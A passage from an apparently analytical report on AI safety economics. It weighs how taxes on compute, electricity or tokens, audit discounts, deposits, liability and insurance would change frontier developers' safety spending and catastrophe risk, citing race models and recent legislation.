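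This arithmetic works for harms that grow with use, such as bad legal advice, but not for harms that a single release can cause. If a terrorist needs only one answer to build a weapon, a 7.5% drop in everyone else's questions hardly reduces the risk.

### Safety as an investment or a race

Developers do much of their safety work once per model, not once per answer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this kind of spending for everyday errors such as toxic output and unqualified advice, but not for catastrophic risks. In the paper, a model provider and the companies that build on its model can each pay for more safety training data, which makes accidents rarer across everything they sell.

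In this model, companies invest more in safety when the market is bigger or the penalty for each accident is higher. They invest less when the computing used to answer requests costs more, because they sell less. A charge can therefore reduce safety investment even if the safety work itself isn't charged. The effect may be small, though. If quadrupling the safety data halves the accident rate, Tsoy's formula implies that a 7.5% fall in sales cuts safety investment by about 5%. Each use becomes 2.6% more likely to cause an accident, but total accidents still fall by about 5%.

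The result is less certain when developers are racing. In a model by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, each developer divides the computing it buys between safety and performance. Better performance helps it win but can also make its system harder to keep safe:

**Odds of avoiding a disaster = constant × (safety computing)^α ÷ (performance computing)^(θβ)**

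α measures how strongly safety responds to computing, β measures how strongly performance does, and θ measures how much harder safety gets as performance improves. A higher price for computing leads developers to buy less of it for both safety and performance. If the developers are identical, the higher price makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a price increase halves both kinds of computing. The odds of avoiding a disaster then improve by 41% if θ is 2, but worsen by 16% if θ is 0.5. Jensen and colleagues chose values of θ to explore rather than estimating it, and they note that researchers know far less about how safety responds to computing than about how performance does. Until someone measures θ, the model cannot show whether a price increase would improve or worsen the odds.

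### Evidence on cost and competition

Direct evidence would show how developers changed their safety budgets after their costs rose, but available accounts make that hard to see. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses Anthropic's filings to show that at least 62% of its computing spending in 2025, and at least 73% in the first half of 2026, went to something other than serving paying customers. That share combines safety work with research on stronger models, internal use and service to free users, so a company could move half its safety budget to the other uses without changing the total.

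Studying Virginia's tax is unlikely to settle the question, because the tax adds well under 1% to the cost of renting a chip. An effect that small would be indistinguishable from the yearly changes in safety budgets that have other causes.

The evidence on competition is a little better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies that invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to those that put speed first, and that incentives are weak where harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. In a laboratory game described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players' choices depended on their position in the race and on what their opponents did. These patterns came from exploratory analysis that was not preregistered. The experiment varied only the risk to the player, not costs or the strength of the competition,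 so it doesn't test the effect of a charge.

### More time for safety work

Supporters of charges can argue that slower growth gives safety researchers time to catch up. In the previous section's estimates, an 18% increase in computing costs might delay Anthropic by six weeks, and a 2% increase would delay it by at most a week.

A model of competing AI labs gives a rough idea of what that time might be worth. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) covers the period from when AI automates machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main scenario, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. The 75% comes from another group's worked example and is not an estimate, and Gan treats it as the top of a range that starts at 25%.

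Gan adds up the risk in each month to get a cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A probability of 75% corresponds to a hazard of 1.39. At racing speed, each extra month lowers the hazard by about 0.083. If every lab slowed down by six weeks, the probability would therefore fall from 75% to about 72%. A one-week delay would lower it to about 74.5%.

The delay helps only because researchers keep learning how to make AI safe. If they learned nothing in that time, the delay would increase the risk in Gan's scenario, because people would be exposed to dangerous models for longer.

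A charge can also free up computing that a lab then uses to build stronger models instead of improving safety. In Gan's work on allocation, a lab starts by using 50% of its computing for research on stronger models, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. Suppose a token tax cuts customers' use by 11%, which frees about 5% of the lab's total computing. Moving all of it to research on stronger models would speed up that research by about 5%, while moving all of it to safety would roughly double safety computing. The tax doesn't favor either choice, but a lab in a race has an obvious reason to put the freed computing into stronger models.

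A rule about how labs use their computing could reduce risk much more than a six-week delay. Gan finds that moving computing from customers to safety, mostly early on, would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any new capability. Customers would lose the equivalent of about two months of service. These estimates depend on many assumptions, but under the same assumptions a six-week delay would lower the probability by only three percentage points.

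### Money and records for inspectors

Charges can also pay for oversight. Faivre and Cen report that Congress provided up to $10 million in fiscal 2026 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that evaluates AI models. Virginia's electricity tax can raise sixty times as much in a year. Faivre and Cen cite as a precedent the fees that tobacco companies pay toward their own regulation.

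But a legislature has to set the money aside for this purpose. Virginia didn't, and Senator Mark Kelly's proposed AI Horizon Fund would spend technology companies' contributions on workers, infrastructure and environmental repair. A legislature could also pay for inspectors out of general taxes.

New York has adopted a charge that funds oversight. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act creates an office in the department to carry out the law, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. Large developers of the most advanced models must each pay a share of that office's costs, according to an online encyclopedia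 article, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The safety incentive comes from the office's findings and from fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, because sharing the office's costs doesn't in itself reward more careful developers.

Safety research might need far more money than any of these charges could raise. Gilson (2026) reports that the economist Charles Jones estimates the United States should spend at least 1% of its GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, on reducing AI's risk to human survival. Jones also suggests that a tax on AI chips could fund safety research, according to the same article. Actual spending is close to zero as a share of GDP, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). Virginia's maximum of $600 million a year is about 0.2% of Jones's minimum.

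Jones's figure is very uncertain. In 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount to spend averaged about 8% of GDP, but in about a third of them it was zero, because the risk was negligible or the spending wouldn't have worked. Neither result depends on the cost of water or grid capacity, so a corrective charge on those inputs would raise the right amount for safety only by coincidence.

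Collecting a charge also creates records. Under the token tax in *Position*, the cloud company that runs a model would check how many tokens the developer had sold. If that failed, it would apply a standard rate based on average use and, as a last resort, inspect the system from the inside. Cloud companies already record how much computing a customer uses and whether it is for training or for answering requests. An inspector could use such records to spot a large unreported training run.

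Power and data records would be less useful for judging whether a model is safe. A power meter gives the same reading for a safety test as for an experiment that makes a model better at hacking. Data records might show that a developer trained on instructions for making weapons, but not whether the finished model would share them. A tax also gives developers, especially those that run their own data centers, a reason to hide the activity that inspectors want to see.

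### Fewer developers, or less careful ones

High fixed costs, such as expensive data licenses, could drive some developers out of the race. In Gan's race model that makes the survivors slow down, because each has fewer rivals to beat and bears a larger share of the danger it creates:

| Racing labs | Computing used for research on stronger models | Time to the endpoint | Probability of catastrophe |
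|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18.0 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

These figures assume that, if all labs work at a given speed, adding another doesn't change the industry's total danger. If each lab instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, labs may slow down as more join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

Even two companies may race to develop AI. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how fast to develop AI, and a disaster would end both their profits. They can sustain a pause when their AI is equally advanced and not too far beyond what is safe. But racing at full speed can also be stable, even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI does.

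A charge's effect on safety also depends on which developers fall behind. Jensen and colleagues find that when safety and performance conflict strongly, developers with similar abilities cut more corners, so a charge that widened the leader's advantage might help. But players who fell behind in the laboratory game made riskier choices, which suggests that widening the gap could instead reduce safety. If only a few developers remained, they could also be harder to control. Bornstein and Bedi ask whether any government could stop one of a few dominant companies once it had built an AI as capable as people.

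Charges can also shift business to developers that don't pay them. Suppose the charged developers lose 8% of their use, and a quarter of that goes to others whose models do five times as much harm per unit of use. For every 100 units of harm before the charge, there are now 92 from the charged developers and 10 from the others. Total harm rises by 2%, although people use less AI. If a quarter of the lost use moves, the charge increases total harm whenever the other models are more than four times as harmful.

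### Tying a charge to safety

A government could try to remove the conflict by exempting the computing that developers use for safety tests. In the equation at the start, this sets *t* to zero for safety work, so care per unit returns to its original level. But developers would decide what to call a safety test. A developer that owes $100 million before the exemption and actually uses 5% of its computing for safety would save $5 million by reporting truthfully, but $25 million by labeling a quarter of its computing as safety work.

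Auditors would struggle to catch this, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. An exemption also works against the charge's original purpose, since generating power for a safety test pollutes the air as much as generating it for anything else. A cleaner design would charge for all the electricity and pay a separate subsidy for safety work, although the subsidy would need the same policing.

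Lower rates for developers that pass an audit would give them a stronger reason to cooperate. A company with $10 billion in revenue would save $200 million a year if its royalty fell from 5% to 3%. That saving would also give it a strong reason to find a lenient auditor. Faivre and Cen, who suggest reduced taxes for systems that do well on safety benchmarks, warn that companies may satisfy the test while barely changing the risk. The discount also gives developers no reason to improve further once they have passed.

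A discount for one careful developer works like a subsidy, and it can make a race more dangerous. Jensen and colleagues find that a small subsidy can reduce safety, because the developer that gets it may spend the money on performance. A large enough subsidy has the opposite effect, because the other developers can no longer compete and the favored one can concentrate on safety. Subsidizing a developer that is only slightly more worried about safety than its rivals often reduces safety.

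Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and the chip designer Nvidia, agreed to safety controls and audits in September 2026 under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, according to Gan, so a government that wanted to reward compliance would have to provide the money itself. In Gan's race model, requiring every lab to use 25% of its computing for safety, without a speed limit, would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%. The probability would fall further if the labs didn't respond by putting more computing into the race.

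Bornstein and Bedi propose a deposit that a developer gets back with interest if its model causes no safety problems for a set period. This rewards care directly, but only up to the size of the deposit. If a developer could reduce the chance of a $10 billion accident from 5% to 3%, the extra care would be worth $200 million to society but, with a $100 million deposit at stake, only $2 million to the developer. The developer would also have a reason to hide accidents until it got the deposit back.

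A charge on output that other people must check has an advantage over the other input charges because it raises care. Better output needs less checking, so x′(s) is negative. For example, an AI company might send volunteer projects 1,000 security reports, of which 850 are false. If it had to pay the $200 that each false report costs to check, it would owe $170,000. A filter that cut the false reports to 500 would reduce the charge by $70,000. The charge works only where the recipient can identify the sender, and it covers the cost of checking but not the damage from errors that nobody catches.

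### Liability and insurance

Liability avoids most of these problems because it puts a price on the harm itself. A developer that finds a cheaper way to prevent accidents can use it without asking anyone to approve it as safety work. Liability also raises the price of a service in proportion to the harm it does, so buyers use fewer dangerous services, not just fewer that need a lot of power.

Safety investment doesn't necessarily depend on which company the law holds liable. Tsoy's main model assumes that the companies using an AI model bear the cost of accidents, not its provider. The provider still has some reason to invest in safety, because it can charge those companies more for a safer model. Making the provider liable gives a similar result. In both cases the provider may invest too little, because it collects only part of the benefit its investment brings to the other companies. Tsoy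 finds that fines for accidents raise safety investment but reduce profits and may slow adoption, while subsidies raise both investment and profits at the taxpayer's expense.

Courts can do little about harms they can't trace. If a thousand people each lose $50 because of bad advice, few will sue, and some won't know that AI wrote it. Courts also can't make a company pay more than it's worth. A company worth $50 billion that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage imposes an expected cost of $10 billion, but it will consider only its own expected loss of $500 million (1% of $50 billion). If the catastrophe would also destroy the courts, the company expects to pay nothing. A government worried about such cases has to act before the harm happens, by requiring tests or blocking a release.

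Insurance can fill part of the gap between what a company owns and what it might owe, but it can also weaken the incentive to take care. If a policy covers all harm at a flat premium, the developer in the first table goes back to spending $4 on safety instead of $9, because extra care no longer saves it anything. The premium has to fall when the developer takes more care, so the insurer has to inspect the developer's work.

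Insurers may not yet be basing premiums for many AI risks on how careful a company is. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most of the AI harms seen so far. Where those policies were written without AI in mind, careful and careless companies may be paying the same premium.

Some proposals would reduce liability in return for other safeguards. Bornstein and Bedi describe one from 2025 in which AI companies that chose to meet safety standards set by private bodies under government supervision would be protected from lawsuits over misuse of their products. That would make sense if meeting the standards required at least as much care as companies take under the threat of lawsuits. Otherwise, a company could meet the standards and spend less on safety than before.
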